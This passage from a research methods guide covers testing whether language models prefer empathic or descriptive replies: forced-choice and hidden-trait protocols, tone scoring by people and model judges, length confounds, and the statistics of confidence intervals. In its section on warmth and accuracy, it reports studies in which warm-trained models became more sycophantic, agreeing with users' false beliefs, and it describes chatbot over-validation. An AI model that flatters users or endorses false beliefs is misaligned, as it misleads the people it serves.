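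This method can detect a slight preference even when ten sampled answers would all be the same, but it doesn't remove position effects, so each pair still has to appear in both orders. It also poorly suits models that write out their reasoning before answering. That reasoning has often determined the answer before the model reaches the letter, so the letter's probability reflects only one piece of reasoning. A researcher would have to sample the reasoning many times, which loses the method's main advantage. Another limitation is that the model only has to choose a kind of reply, without writing one.

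### Acting on a hidden choice

In the three designs so far, the model states its choice, which may not match what it does. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, avoided this problem by keeping the choice hidden. They trained small models to take on personas, such as a sarcastic or a loving assistant, and wanted to measure the change without asking the models to describe themselves. Earlier studies had found only a weak link between models' self-reported personality and how people perceive it.

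Their instructions named two traits, drawn at random from a list of 144, and told the model to adopt one for the whole conversation without revealing which. The model then answered an ordinary user's message from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. A second language model, the judge, read the answer and decided which of the two traits it showed. The list includes "empathetic", "detached", "factual" and "literal", so an adaptation needs little new material:

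> In the conversation that follows, respond in the manner of one of two traits: empathetic or detached. Pick whichever you would most like to adopt and keep to it. Do not mention or explain your choice.

The message about the dog would then arrive as an ordinary request.

Maiya and colleagues collected 25,000 judged responses for each test and turned them into Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players by their wins and losses. If two traits have scores R₁ and R₂, the usual formula predicts that the model will show the first with probability

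p = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A trait that scores 100 points above another is expected to be chosen over it about 64% of the time. Each score pools a trait's results against all the others, because 144 traits make 10,296 pairs and 25,000 responses give only two or three per pair. The pooled results are enough to rank "empathetic" among the other traits. But measuring how often "empathetic" is chosen over "detached" would take many runs of that pair, since a trait can do well against "arrogant" and "foolish" but poorly against another trait.

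They repeated the test with three wordings, asking the model for the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like it, or a random one. The random version serves as a baseline because a model that picked at random would show no preference. Any preference in that version must come from something else, such as a tendency to write warmly or a judge that detects warmth more easily than detachment.

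The judge's mistakes affect the rate even when they favour neither side. If a model acts empathetically in 80% of runs and the judge identifies each trait correctly 90% of the time, the recorded rate will be

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

The trait words create the same problem as the deck labels. "Detached" sounds unattractive. "Factual" could replace it, but that word sounds like a compliment, and many replies are both empathetic and factual. Results for one model may also be a poor guide to another. Maiya and colleagues tested three models, each from a different company, and before the persona training the models' trait rankings had an average correlation of only 0.44.

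The hidden choice is the closest of the four designs to ordinary use, because the model writes a normal reply to a normal message. The design in which the model chooses a task and then does it is closest to the human experiment. The protocol below uses this second design because it produces a stated choice and a written reply in the same run, so a researcher can compare them.

### A protocol to run

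The task can start with 20 emotional scenarios, each one or two sentences long. They should range from bereavement to minor disappointments, and some should involve people who could use a plain account, such as a tenant who has to write to an insurer about a flooded flat. If every scenario is a recent death, models may choose empathy every time, and the task would then show no difference between them.

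The adapted task can use the prompt from the first design, in which both task descriptions have 13 words and ask for about 20 words of writing. The lengths should match because a model might prefer the option that calls for more writing, or for less. A second version of the prompt tests whether the model's choice depends on Sam reading the reply. It says that Sam's dog died this morning and Sam has to leave for work in an hour, and asks for a note that Sam will never see. If the model chooses empathy much less often in this version, it probably chose empathy some of the time in the original to avoid sending a cold reply to someone in distress.

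The options still differ in a way that has nothing to do with feelings, since one requires inference and the other only restating. A control pair can test whether this matters:

> A user writes: "The bakery on our corner now opens at seven on Saturdays instead of eight, and it has stopped selling rye bread." Choose one of these tasks and do it.
> A: Write a reply of about 20 words that suggests likely reasons for this change.
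> B: Write a reply of about 20 words that sets out details of this change.
> Put only the letter on the first line, then write the reply.

If a model picks the reasons in 85% of control runs and the feelings in 88% of emotional runs, that is weak evidence that it prefers empathy. It may just prefer tasks that add something to the message. The control scenarios should also be far removed from personal life. In *Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (2024), people who described a relationship rated the empathy required at 4.94, not far below the 5.61 given by people who wrote advice.

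Research on training shows how much a control can change a conclusion. Earlier work had found that models trained to be warmer became less reliable. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ordinary chatbot conversations that had not been made warmer, and its score on a set of maths problems fell from 0.39 to 0.25. After training on warm rewrites of the same conversations, it scored 0.41, so warmth could not have caused the decline in that model on that test. Warm training did lead to some losses on other tests, and the researchers conclude that both the data and the tone matter.

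The adapted test can use 20 emotional and 20 control scenarios, with both variants of each. Every pair appears in both orders, so the empathic task is A in half the requests and B in the other half. With five runs per combination, each scenario needs 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 requests, and the whole test needs 800. Each request starts a new conversation, and the requests run in random order. The tester records the exact model version, date, temperature, reasoning setting and any developer instructions, because a provider can change a model without changing its name.

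Decide how to classify the answers before collecting any. Otherwise it is tempting to count an ambiguous answer in whichever way suits the hypothesis.

| Output | Record as |
|---|---|
| One letter, then a reply | Valid choice |
| One letter, with a remark about having no feelings | Valid choice, with the remark noted |
| Both letters, "either" or "it depends" | Invalid, no preference |
| A statement that it can't or won't choose | Invalid, refusal |
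| Advice or another reply with no letter | Invalid, off task |
| Empty or broken output | Technical failure, sent again once |

If the reply doesn't match the letter, evaluators should keep the letter as the choice and report the mismatch separately. Repeating a refused request until the model answers would hide how often it refused. Nahum and colleagues discarded the rare cases in which a provider's system blocked an answer, which probably did little harm because their tasks were so varied. In an empathy test, however, the blocked scenarios could be the ones about suicide or abuse, and discarding them without comment would remove the most emotional part of the test.

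Suppose the 400 emotional requests produce 260 empathic choices, 100 descriptive ones and 40 invalid answers. The choice rate among valid answers is 260/360, or about 72%. It would have been 65% if all 40 invalid answers had been descriptive, and 75% if all had been empathic. Reporting this range alongside the rate shows how much the invalid answers could matter.

A low number of invalid answers doesn't prove that the model has a preference, because the prompt demands a letter. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared forced choices with a version that also allowed "Equal Preference" and "Depends", using 24 models and questions about values such as truthfulness and privacy. When asked which of two values mattered more, the models gave a neutral answer at least 48% of the time, and some gave nothing else. The models differed more in concrete dilemmas, where some Llama models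 still mostly picked a side, while versions of Mistral's 8B model were neutral in nearly every case. Many preferences that look firm in a forced choice may therefore appear only because the prompt ruled out any other answer.

It is better to run the forced choice first and then send the same scenarios again with a third option, "C: I have no preference between these tasks", placed last in both orders. The choice rate comes from the forced version, because a model that picks a neutral option 95% of the time leaves too few choices to count. The share of C answers gives an idea of how many of the forced choices the model would still make if it weren't forced to choose.

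## Scoring empathic tone in written replies

A model that chooses the empathic task may still write only "Sorry about your dog. Hope work goes okay." To distinguish such a reply from a warmer one, a researcher needs a tone score, a number for how empathic the reply is. People or a language model can assign the score, or software can calculate it by counting different kinds of phrases in the reply.

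### Ratings by people

The most direct method shows people a message and a reply and asks for a rating:

> A user wrote: "My dog died this morning and I have to leave for work in an hour."
> Reply: "I'm so sorry about your dog. Having to face work so soon afterwards sounds really hard."
> How empathic is this reply? (1 = not at all, 5 = extremely)

Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 593 replies to 101 Reddit posts in which someone sought support. The replies came from people with a psychology background and from three language models. Another 500 people rated the replies on a five-point scale without knowing who had written them. The human replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' averages ranged from 4.14 to 4.20.

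Some raters give nearly everything a 4 and others rarely go above 3, so a reply's average depends partly on who happened to rate it. The usual remedy is a statistical model that splits each rating into parts:

rating = writer's average + rater's leniency + quality of this reply + error.

Because each person rated several replies, the analysis can estimate and adjust for that person's leniency. Shi and colleagues instead noticed that people disagreed about the scores but mostly agreed about which of two replies to the same question was more empathic. They therefore took the median of three to five ratings for each reply and used only the order of the medians. No participant saw more than one reply to the same question, so nobody could rate replies by comparing them.

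Writers' ratings of their own empathy are a poor substitute for outside ratings. In *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication*, 968 people wrote supportive messages to a simulated person in trouble. Afterwards, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but language model judges rated only 9% that highly. The two sets of scores were almost unrelated, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the mismatch.

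### A language model as judge

The protocol in the previous section produces 800 replies. With four raters each, that means 3,200 human ratings for one model, which is why many researchers give the job to another language model. A judge prompt might look like this, with levels condensed from the ones Shi and colleagues used:

> Score the empathy of the reply from 1 to 5.
> 1: ignores the emotion, or is blunt or dismissive.
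> 2: a little generic sympathy.
> 3: clearly acknowledges the feeling, but in a general way.
> 4: warm, and responds to what the person needs emotionally.
> 5: very compassionate, and precise about what the person feels.
> Judge only empathy, and ignore whether the reply is correct or detailed.

Shi and colleagues tried five prompts with GPT-4o and kept the one that agreed best with human ratings of replies to mental-health questions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Disagreements are penalised by the square of their size, so scoring a 5 as a 1 is penalised sixteen times as much as scoring it as a 4. The chosen prompt reached 0.764, which is good agreement, but the figure is probably a little too high because they used the same ratings to choose the prompt and to calculate its score.

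Northwestern University's *What chatbots can teach humans about empathy* describes a 2026 comparison of language model judges with two groups of people. The researchers collected 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support. Three language models, three experts in empathic communication and hundreds of laypeople judged the conversations on questions such as whether the reply tried to explore the other person's experiences and feelings. The models were "almost as good as human experts", which may mean that they agreed with the experts almost as closely as the experts agreed with one another, and they did much better than the laypeople. The account gives no agreement figures, so the size of either gap is unclear. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are also well behind current ones.

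Three experts are a small group to set the standard, and whether experts should set it at all depends on what is being measured. Lay ratings are less accurate than expert ratings for judging whether a reply uses techniques that specialists recommend. But laypeople are more like the people who receive the replies, so a judge that agrees with specialists may mispredict how a reply will strike its recipient.

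*Practicing with Language Models* tested this in the follow-up experiment described earlier by comparing a language model's scores with ordinary people's choices between two conversations. The model scored each conversation on six behaviours. The total goes up for encouraging the other person to say more, validating emotions and demonstrating understanding, and down for giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself and dismissing emotions.

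Each extra point of difference in the judged scores multiplied the odds of picking the higher-scored conversation by 1.15. Starting from even odds, one point moves the chance from 50% to about 53%. Totals can differ by more than 20 points, so the effect adds up:

| Difference in judged score | Picked the higher-scored conversation | Predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 51% | 51% |
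| 5 points | 73% | 65% |
| 10 points | 93% | 79% |

A judge like this can tell a good conversation from a bad one but is little help in comparing two similar ones. The researchers also ranked all 150 conversations by people's choices, and that ranking correlated at 0.75 with the judge's scores. Averaging over many choices removes much of the noise that makes a single comparison hard to predict.

Coaching from a language model raised people's scores by about 2.9 points. The study estimates that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but its own fitted curve gives about 58% for a difference of 2.9, so the estimate may be too high. The supporters in all of these conversations were human, and a judge might rank replies from language models less accurately because they vary less.

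### Counting what the reply does

A judge gives a reply one score without showing the reasons for it. Labelling each phrase with one of the ten tactics that Gueorguieva and colleagues identified makes those reasons visible. The table gives an example of each tactic, addressed to the dog's owner.

| Part of empathy | Tactic | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Emotional expression | "I'm so sorry." |
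| | Empowerment | "You'll get through today." |
| | Validation | "Anyone would find that hard." |
| Perspective taking | Information | "Many vets can keep the body until evening." |
| | Paraphrasing | "You lost your dog and still have to go to work." |
| | Reappraisal | "There was nothing more you could have done." |
| | Self-disclosure | "I went to work the day my cat died." |
| Concern | Advice | "Ask for the day off." |
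| | Assistance | "I'm here if you want to talk." |
| | Questioning | "How long had you had him?" |

This method divides sentences into phrases and gives each phrase at most one label. In "It's understandable that you don't want to go in today", the first three words are validation and the rest is paraphrasing. Several pieces of advice in a row count as one. Three trained people who labelled the same 100 replies agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

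The total count of empathic tactics is a flawed way to compare empathic with descriptive responses because it includes restatements of fact. The codebook counts restating what someone said as paraphrasing, so "Your dog died this morning. You are due at work today" uses an empathic tactic. A researcher would do better to count only the tactics that address feelings, mainly emotional expression and validation, and to check by hand whether each paraphrase mentions a feeling or only a fact.

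Those same two tactics are hard for software to label. Before using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to do the labelling in their second study, Gueorguieva and colleagues compared its labels with the human ones. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the software finds most of the right phrases and marks few wrong ones. The score was 0.91 for assistance and 0.84 for advice, but 0.59 for validation and 0.57 for emotional expression.

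The instruments also score advice differently. Advice adds to the tactic count, but *Practicing with Language Models* lowers the score for unsolicited advice. An unsolicited "Message your manager now and ask for the day off" would gain a point under the first system and lose some under the second. Two studies can therefore report opposite results about the same replies and both be correct by their own definitions.

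### One template for most replies

The labels turn a reply into a string of letters, which makes it possible to search for patterns in the order of tactics. Take this reply to the dog's owner:

> I'm so sorry about your dog. You have to be at work in an hour, and it makes sense if you can't face it. You could ask your manager for the day off. Many employers allow leave for this.

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that most replies from language models use empathic tactics in the same order. They may open with an expression of emotion, followed by paraphrasing and validation in either order. Some then add another expression of emotion or some encouragement before a mix of advice, information and more paraphrasing. Longer replies alternate between reassurance and advice until they end.

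The researchers looked for this template in 3,265 replies from six language models and 1,290 written by people. The first study used the 101 posts and the writers with a psychology background. The second used 1,000 other posts and newer versions of the models. Its human replies were the most popular Reddit comments of at least 100 words, one from each post.

| | Replies that match the template | Share of a matching reply that the template covers |
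|---|---|---|
| First study, models | 83–90% | 85–92% |
| First study, people | 40% | 82% |
| Second study, models | 60–83% | 81–91% |
| Second study, people | 6% | 90% |

The researchers built the template by searching the replies in the first study, so it was bound to fit them well. The second study is a better test because its replies weren't used to build the template. The template still matched most of the models' replies, although the share of Qwen's replies that matched fell from 90% to 60% between versions. Mistakes in the automatic labelling probably matter less here than in a plain count. For example, the template accepts either validation or paraphrasing at the start, so confusing the two there doesn't affect whether a reply matches.

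The contrast with people is harder to interpret because the writers had different instructions. Every model was told to act as a peer supporter and write between 100 and 150 words. The first group of people wrote as a close friend with no set length, and the Reddit commenters had no instructions at all. The human figure was 40% in the first group and 6% among the Reddit commenters, so it depends heavily on who is writing and why. About two-thirds of the Reddit comments disclosed something about the commenter's own life, compared with 17% of the replies in the first group and none of the models' replies in that study. The template has no place for self-disclosure, so a comment that opens with "I went to work the day my cat died" fails to match it from the first phrase.

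The number of writers also differs, since a thousand Reddit comments come from up to a thousand people, while a thousand GPT-4o replies come from one system. One person who answered a thousand posts might settle into a routine too, but that wouldn't explain why three companies' models have nearly the same routine.

A tone score that rewards the template will give most models high marks for nearly every reply. This makes it poor at telling models apart, and it could make a model look sensitive to each person when it is following the same steps for a bereavement and a missed promotion. It would also mark down a reply like this one:

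> I went to work the day my cat died and cried in the stockroom. Go in late if you can.

Some people would find that more comforting than a polished condolence. A count of template tactics would give it credit only for the advice.

*Practicing with Language Models* gives evidence that messages with high empathy scores also tend to be alike. The researchers had four language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, play the supporter. They measured how far each message was from the most similar message by another supporter in the same situation, on a scale where 0 means identical in meaning. The models' messages scored well for empathy but averaged a distance of 0.18 to 0.20, compared with 0.44 for randomly chosen people. Among people, the top-scoring tenth were also more alike than the rest, at 0.35 to 0.38. Good support may have less room for variety than bad support. The judge may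 also have learned what supportive messages usually look like and be scoring messages by how closely they match.

Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template explains why people rate models' replies so highly. Their studies make this plausible but don't test it, because the models' replies also differ from the human ones in many other ways. A direct test would reorder a reply, or replace its validation with a personal story, and have people rate both versions. A researcher who already has a tone score can more easily run the template over the replies and report the share that match beside the average score. If the judge scores replies outside the template lower but people don't, the judge's scores depend on the replies' form.

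### The effect of length

Longer replies can seem warmer regardless of their content, and replies that address someone's feelings usually need more words. Length is therefore a confound when scoring empathic tone.

In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, two of the three models wrote shorter replies than the people did, so length can't fully explain the models' higher ratings. The second-to-last column of this table is the tactic count divided by length, and the last column is the average empathy rating.

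| Writer | Words | Tactics | Tactics per 100 words | Rated empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 234 | 12.2 | 5.2 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 15.9 | 6.8 | 4.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 147 | 10.5 | 7.1 | 4.14 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 10.9 | 6.6 | 4.20 |

People used more tactics in total than Llama or Qwen, yet raters found people's replies less empathic. Dividing the totals by length ranks people last, as the raters did. Four writers are too few to prove that density matters more than quantity, and density doesn't rank the three models in the same order as the raters did. But the table does show that using raw counts can reverse a comparison between a long-winded writer and a brief one.

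Shi and colleagues demonstrate the confound most clearly. They had GPT-4o write an empathetic reply to each question and a colder one of similar length and content, and had a smaller model write a short neutral reply. The researchers then used seven automatic evaluators to pick the more empathic of two replies, and checked the results against the order of the human ratings. Two evaluators were language model judges. Four were versions of a smaller program trained on about 45,000 rated texts, either to sort replies into five levels or to predict a score directly. The seventh was SocioT Warmth, an existing measure calculated from the probabilities that the early language model GPT-2 assigns to a text.

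| Evaluator | Empathetic or short neutral reply | Empathetic or colder reply of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 98.7% | 57.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 99.7% | 59.7% |
| Trained, five levels | 90.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained, direct score | 97.0% | 58.3% |
| Trained, with ranking of rewrites | 97.7% | 58.3% |
| The same, with rescaled ratings | 85.3% | 55.0% |
| SocioT Warmth | 11.7% | 50.7% |

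A program that only counted words would probably have scored about as well as the near-perfect results in the middle column, because the empathetic reply was longer by design and people almost always rated it higher. When the replies were similar in length, agreement fell to between 55% and 61%.

SocioT Warmth did far worse than guessing against the short neutral replies, so its errors were systematic rather than random. When the researchers tested it on eight short phrases, "Just OK." scored highest, at 0.187. The longest condolence, which said how tough things sounded, apologised and offered to listen, scored lowest, at 0.091. The measure seems to give shorter replies higher scores on texts like these. When lengths were nearly equal, its disadvantage shrank to a few points, and on factual questions it did slightly better than one of the trained programs.

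The right-hand column probably understates what the evaluators can do. Shi and colleagues count near-ties as disagreements, so guessing wouldn't score 50%, and their pairs of replies are hard to tell apart. In one published pair, a user has packed all the kitchen utensils and can't eat a takeaway. The empathetic reply says it understands how frustrating this is. The supposedly non-empathetic reply begins "These things happen to everyone", which Gueorguieva and colleagues would label as validation. It is also longer, at 68 words to 49, so "similar length" was only approximate. For the six better evaluators, agreement was 50% to 55% on everyday questions like this one and 65% to 75% on questions with a factual answer, where the non-empathetic reply could be plain arithmetic.

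The simplest way to remove the confound is to ask for replies of the same length, as the protocol above does with its 20 words. Models don't always comply (GPT-4 Turbo averaged 234 words when the limit was 150), so the researcher has to count the words and compare only replies close in length.

Another way is to measure the effect of length directly by padding the descriptive replies with more facts. Suppose empathic replies average 60 words and a tone score of 4.2, and descriptive ones average 20 words and 2.4. If the descriptive replies score 2.9 after padding to 60 words, length accounts for 0.5 of the 1.8-point gap and the remaining 1.3 points come from something else. With many replies of different lengths, a regression does the same job:

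tone score = a + b × (1 if empathic, 0 if descriptive) + c × log(words) + error,

where b is the difference between the two kinds of reply at equal length. The logarithm reflects the assumption that going from 20 to 40 words matters more than going from 200 to 220. Such a correction can also remove too much. Naming a feeling precisely takes words, and if the extra words are the ones that do it, they are part of the empathy. It is safest to report the gap with and without the correction.

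### Warm replies and wrong answers

Even a perfect tone score would not show whether a reply is correct. Shi and colleagues reproduce an answer to a user who felt overwhelmed by a history project and asked which charity began in London in 1961 after an article in *The Observer*. The model opened with a kind remark about the project and correctly named Amnesty International, but it falsely said that the article appeared in November 1960 and was about prisoners in Northern Ireland. A tone judge would give credit for the opening, and a test that checked only the charity's name would mark the answer as correct.

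Sometimes a reply's warmth is the error. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers behind the Northwestern comparison, gives the example of a chatbot that tells someone they did everything right and that what happened had nothing to do with them. He calls this over-validation, as quoted by Northwestern University. Such a reply would score well on validating emotions whether or not it was true.

Researchers disagree about whether warmth makes models less accurate in general. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models on 1,617 real chatbot conversations in which the assistant's replies had been rewritten in a warmer style. They tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medical questions, and the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage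 points higher than the originals'. The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

Shi and colleagues reply that any further training on such conversations can damage a model, because casual chat is unlike the test questions. They compared ordinary and warm training on three models, using 15,870 conversations. The maths score described earlier came from one of those models. The table shows how many percentage points each model's scores changed from before this training, on the four kinds of test that Ibrahim and colleagues used. "Plain" is the training without added warmth.

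| Test | Llama, plain | Llama, warm | Qwen, plain | Qwen, warm | DeepSeek, plain | DeepSeek, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Common misconceptions | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Honesty under pressure | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |
| Medical questions | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

If warmth caused the damage, the warm-trained models should do clearly worse than the plain ones. They do worse in four of the twelve comparisons, never by more than four points, and better in seven. The training did change their tone, since they scored about a point higher for empathy on a five-point scale. For these models and this method, the results support the reply, because most of the loss occurs without any added warmth.

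The newer study, by Shi and colleagues, holds up less well as a general defence of warmth. As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues trained some of their models on cold rewrites of the same conversations, and those models did not become similarly unreliable. If training on casual chat had caused the damage, it should have affected the cold versions too. Shi and colleagues also trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Ibrahim and colleagues included much larger ones. The warm models in the newer study lost at most 11 points on these tests, so it may not have reproduced the larger effect it set out to explain.

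Some of the results in Shi and colleagues' paper count against its title. They also tested warmth without training, by changing only the instructions at the start of the conversation. GPT-4o mini answered 73% of general knowledge questions correctly with a plain instruction and 62% with the warm one from the 2025 study. Its score on maths problems fell from 92% to 85%. Damage from training can't explain these drops, because the model itself was unchanged. The knowledge test accepts only exact answers, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong for chatty wording, but that is a weaker explanation for the drop in maths. The same warm instruction raised Llama's maths score from 39% to 65% but lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

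In another experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the three models on material that resembled the tests, with either a warm tone throughout or a tone suited to each subject. The warm tone lowered honesty under pressure in all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. The varied tone lowered it by less in two models and raised it in the third. This experiment had no plain version for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of warmth from that of training either, but the warmer version did worse in all three models. A trial that rewarded one model directly for empathy raised its empathy score from 3.59 to 3.92 and lowered its general knowledge and honesty scores by about six points each. It was a single run, also without a control.

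The disputed claim that warmth makes models agree with users more remains almost untested. Before any training, the three models already sided with the user's stated opinion in at least 93% of cases, which left little room for warmth to increase the rate.

Uniform warmth appears to be riskier than warmth that depends on the situation. When instructed to be warm about personal troubles and direct about facts, GPT-4o mini scored 75% on general knowledge and 90% on maths, about the same as with the plain instruction. But its empathy score on the mental-health questions was 3.35, down from 3.67 with the plain instruction, apparently because it over-applied the request to avoid unnecessary warmth.

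Anyone who scores tone should therefore score accuracy separately on the same replies, because a combined score would let kind wording make up for an error such as a wrong deadline. In the scenario about the flooded flat, a judge can rate how the reply responds to the tenant's distress while a person checks every claim about the insurance.

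## Estimating a choice rate from scenarios and runs

The protocol for the adapted task runs each of 20 scenarios five times in each order, producing 200 emotional requests for each version of the prompt. If all 200 answers are valid and 150 are empathic, the choice rate is 75%. Its margin of error depends partly on whether the model tends to choose the same kind of answer in every scenario.

### Two sources of variation

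The usual estimate is the average of the scenarios' own rates:

p̂ = (p̂₁ + p̂₂ + … + p̂ₖ) / k,

where k is the number of scenarios and p̂ᵢ is the share of valid runs of scenario i in which the model takes the empathic option. If every scenario has the same number of valid runs, this equals the simple count. If the model often refuses to answer about bereavement, the simple count gives those scenarios too little weight.

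This estimate could have come out differently for two reasons. The researcher could have written other scenarios, and the model could have answered the same ones differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty of any language model test in this way. For k scenarios with m runs each,

Var(p̂) = σ_B²/k + σ_W²/(km).

The between-scenario variance, σ_B², measures how much the true rates pᵢ differ across scenarios. The within-scenario variance, σ_W², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and measures how much answers to the same scenario vary by chance. More runs per scenario shrink only the term with σ_W², while more scenarios shrink both terms.

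Extra runs therefore soon add little precision. In one of Miller's examples, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. Reading the probabilities of the labels removes the σ_W² term, as endless runs would, but does not reduce the uncertainty about scenarios.

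### 150 empathic choices out of 200

Two different models could produce the 150 empathic choices. An "even" model has a true rate of 75% in every scenario. A "split" model always chooses the empathic option in 15 scenarios and never in the other five.

For the even model, σ_B² is zero and σ_W² is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The standard error is the square root of the estimate's variance, √(0.1875/200) ≈ 0.031. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of 0.75, from about 0.69 to 0.81.

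For the split model, σ_W² is zero and σ_B² is 0.1875. The standard error is √(0.1875/20) ≈ 0.097, and the interval runs from about 0.56 to 0.94. This model makes the same choice in all ten runs of a scenario, so there are only 20 independent observations.

Real models should mostly fall between these extremes. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios:

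ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²).

For a choice between two options, σ_B² and σ_W² always add up to p(1 − p), where p is the overall rate. Replacing them with ρp(1 − p) and (1 − ρ)p(1 − p) turns the variance formula into

Var(p̂) = [p(1 − p) / (km)] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ the design effect. Dividing the 200 answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

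| Model | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 75% in every scenario | 0 | 1 | 200 | 0.69–0.81 |
| In between | 0.3 | 3.7 | 54 | 0.63–0.87 |
| Split: 15 always, 5 never | 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.56–0.94 |

A ρ of about 0.3 is plausible. Miller's example with evenly spread rates has a ρ of one third. He also reports that, on a test of 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, accounting for the correlation between versions of the same problem raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. But maths problems may be a poor guide to condolences, and there seems to be no published value for a choice between empathic and descriptive responses.

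If ρ is 0.3, running the same 20 scenarios 100 times each instead of ten would narrow the interval by only about one point on each side. Writing more scenarios helps more. With 200 total requests, the margin of error is about 12 points for 20 scenarios with ten runs each, 8 points for 50 scenarios with four runs each, and 6 points for 200 scenarios with one run each. A single run per scenario cannot show whether the model would repeat its choice, so 50 scenarios with two runs in each order is a reasonable compromise.

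### Calculating the interval from real data

A researcher can estimate the standard error without knowing ρ in advance, by dividing the standard deviation of the 20 scenario rates by √20. Both kinds of variation affect the spread of these rates, so the standard error includes both. Cameron and colleagues likewise reduced each human participant's 40 choices to one number.

Clustered standard errors extend this to scenarios with unequal numbers of valid answers. The calculation scores each empathic choice as 1 and each descriptive choice as 0, and subtracts the overall rate from every score. It then adds up the differences within each scenario, squares each scenario's total and sums the squares:

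SE = (1/n) × √(Σ (scenario total)²),

where n is the number of answers. In the split model, each of the 15 empathic scenarios has a total of 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and each of the other five has a total of 10 × (−0.75) = −7.5. The squares add up to 375, and √375/200 is again 0.097. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does these calculations and can treat repeated answers to one question as a cluster. The correction can be large. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when he treated all the questions as independent.

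All of these intervals use a normal approximation, which works poorly when there are few scenarios or when the rate is close to 0 or 1. If a model always takes the empathic option in 19 scenarios and never in the 20th, the interval runs from 0.85 to 1.05, although no rate can exceed 1. If it takes the empathic option in all 200 runs, the interval has zero width, even though 20 scenarios can't rule out exceptions. A Wilson interval is safer because it stays between 0 and 1. With each scenario counted as one observation, it runs from 0.84 to 1 for the model with no exceptions and from 0.53 to 0.89 for the split model.

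The formulas also treat the 20 scenarios as a random draw from a larger population. Miller states this assumption, but a researcher who writes 20 scenarios hasn't sampled them from any defined population. If too many of them are about the death of a pet, the interval can't correct for that. Someone who wants to know only how the model responds to these 20 scenarios, perhaps to check whether an update changed anything, can drop the σ_B² term, which makes the split model's rate exactly 75%.

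Comparisons are usually more precise than single rates. The protocol has one version in which Sam will read the reply and another in which Sam never will, and both use the same scenarios. Subtracting one rate from the other within each scenario removes whatever makes that scenario attract empathy in both versions. The 20 differences then serve as the data. If the rates are equally variable in both versions and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but his own figures imply a half.)

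### How often two runs agree

Two runs of one scenario agree if both are empathic or both are descriptive. If the scenario's true rate is p, this happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

The probability that two runs make the same choice is 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625 for the even model and 1 for the split model. Someone who sent the message about the dog twice would get different choices from the even model more than a third of the time, and never from the split model. The split model is more predictable, but it gives the same five people a descriptive reply every time.

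Agreement can be estimated as the share of pairs of runs that make the same choice. If a scenario's ten runs produce seven empathic and three descriptive choices, 21 + 3 = 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%. Putting the observed 70% into the formula gives 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%, which is too high because it includes each run paired with itself.

Agreement depends on the choice rate, so it can't be used alone to compare models. A model with an overall rate of 95% agrees with itself at least 90.5% of the time, even if its few descriptive choices fall at random. Subtracting the agreement A₀ that the overall rate would produce by itself, p² + (1 − p)², gives a fairer measure:

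(A − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A is the average agreement across scenarios. This has the same form as the kappa used for human raters, and it equals ρ. With a choice rate of 75% and an agreement of 74%, it is (0.74 − 0.625)/0.375, or about 0.31.

Some studies instead report modal-response frequency, the share of runs that give the most common answer. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), language models read about two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had smoked, drunk heavily or otherwise harmed their own health. The models rated that patient's responsibility on five- and seven-point scales. The study covered 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and queried each ten times per condition at a temperature of 1. The median modal-response frequency ranged from 63% to 84% across questions.

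Hosseini and colleagues compare these figures with chance levels of 20% for five options and 14% for seven. Those levels are too low, because even if a model answers at random, its most common answer over ten runs will usually exceed an equal share. Random answering would give a modal-response frequency of about 38% over ten runs with five options and about 32% with seven. The observed medians are still far higher, so the models were fairly consistent across runs.

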